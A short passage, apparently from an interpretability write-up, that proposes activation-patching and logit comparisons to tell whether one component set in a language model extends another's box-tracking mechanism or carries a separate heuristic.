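Growth also requires B to do the same kind of work as A. The researchers could test this with a second prompt in which the box's place in the list and its letter lead to different answers, patching each set's output from that prompt into the original. If patching each set changed the answer to the one given by the box's place, for example, B would be extending A's mechanism. If patching A gave the answer based on place but patching B gave the one based on letter, B would contain a different mechanism working alongside A's.

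Researchers would analyse the model's wrong answers separately, comparing the logit of the object the model named with that of the right one. If disabling B lowered the wrong object's logit below the right one's, B would contain a fallback heuristic, and A could still find the right box.
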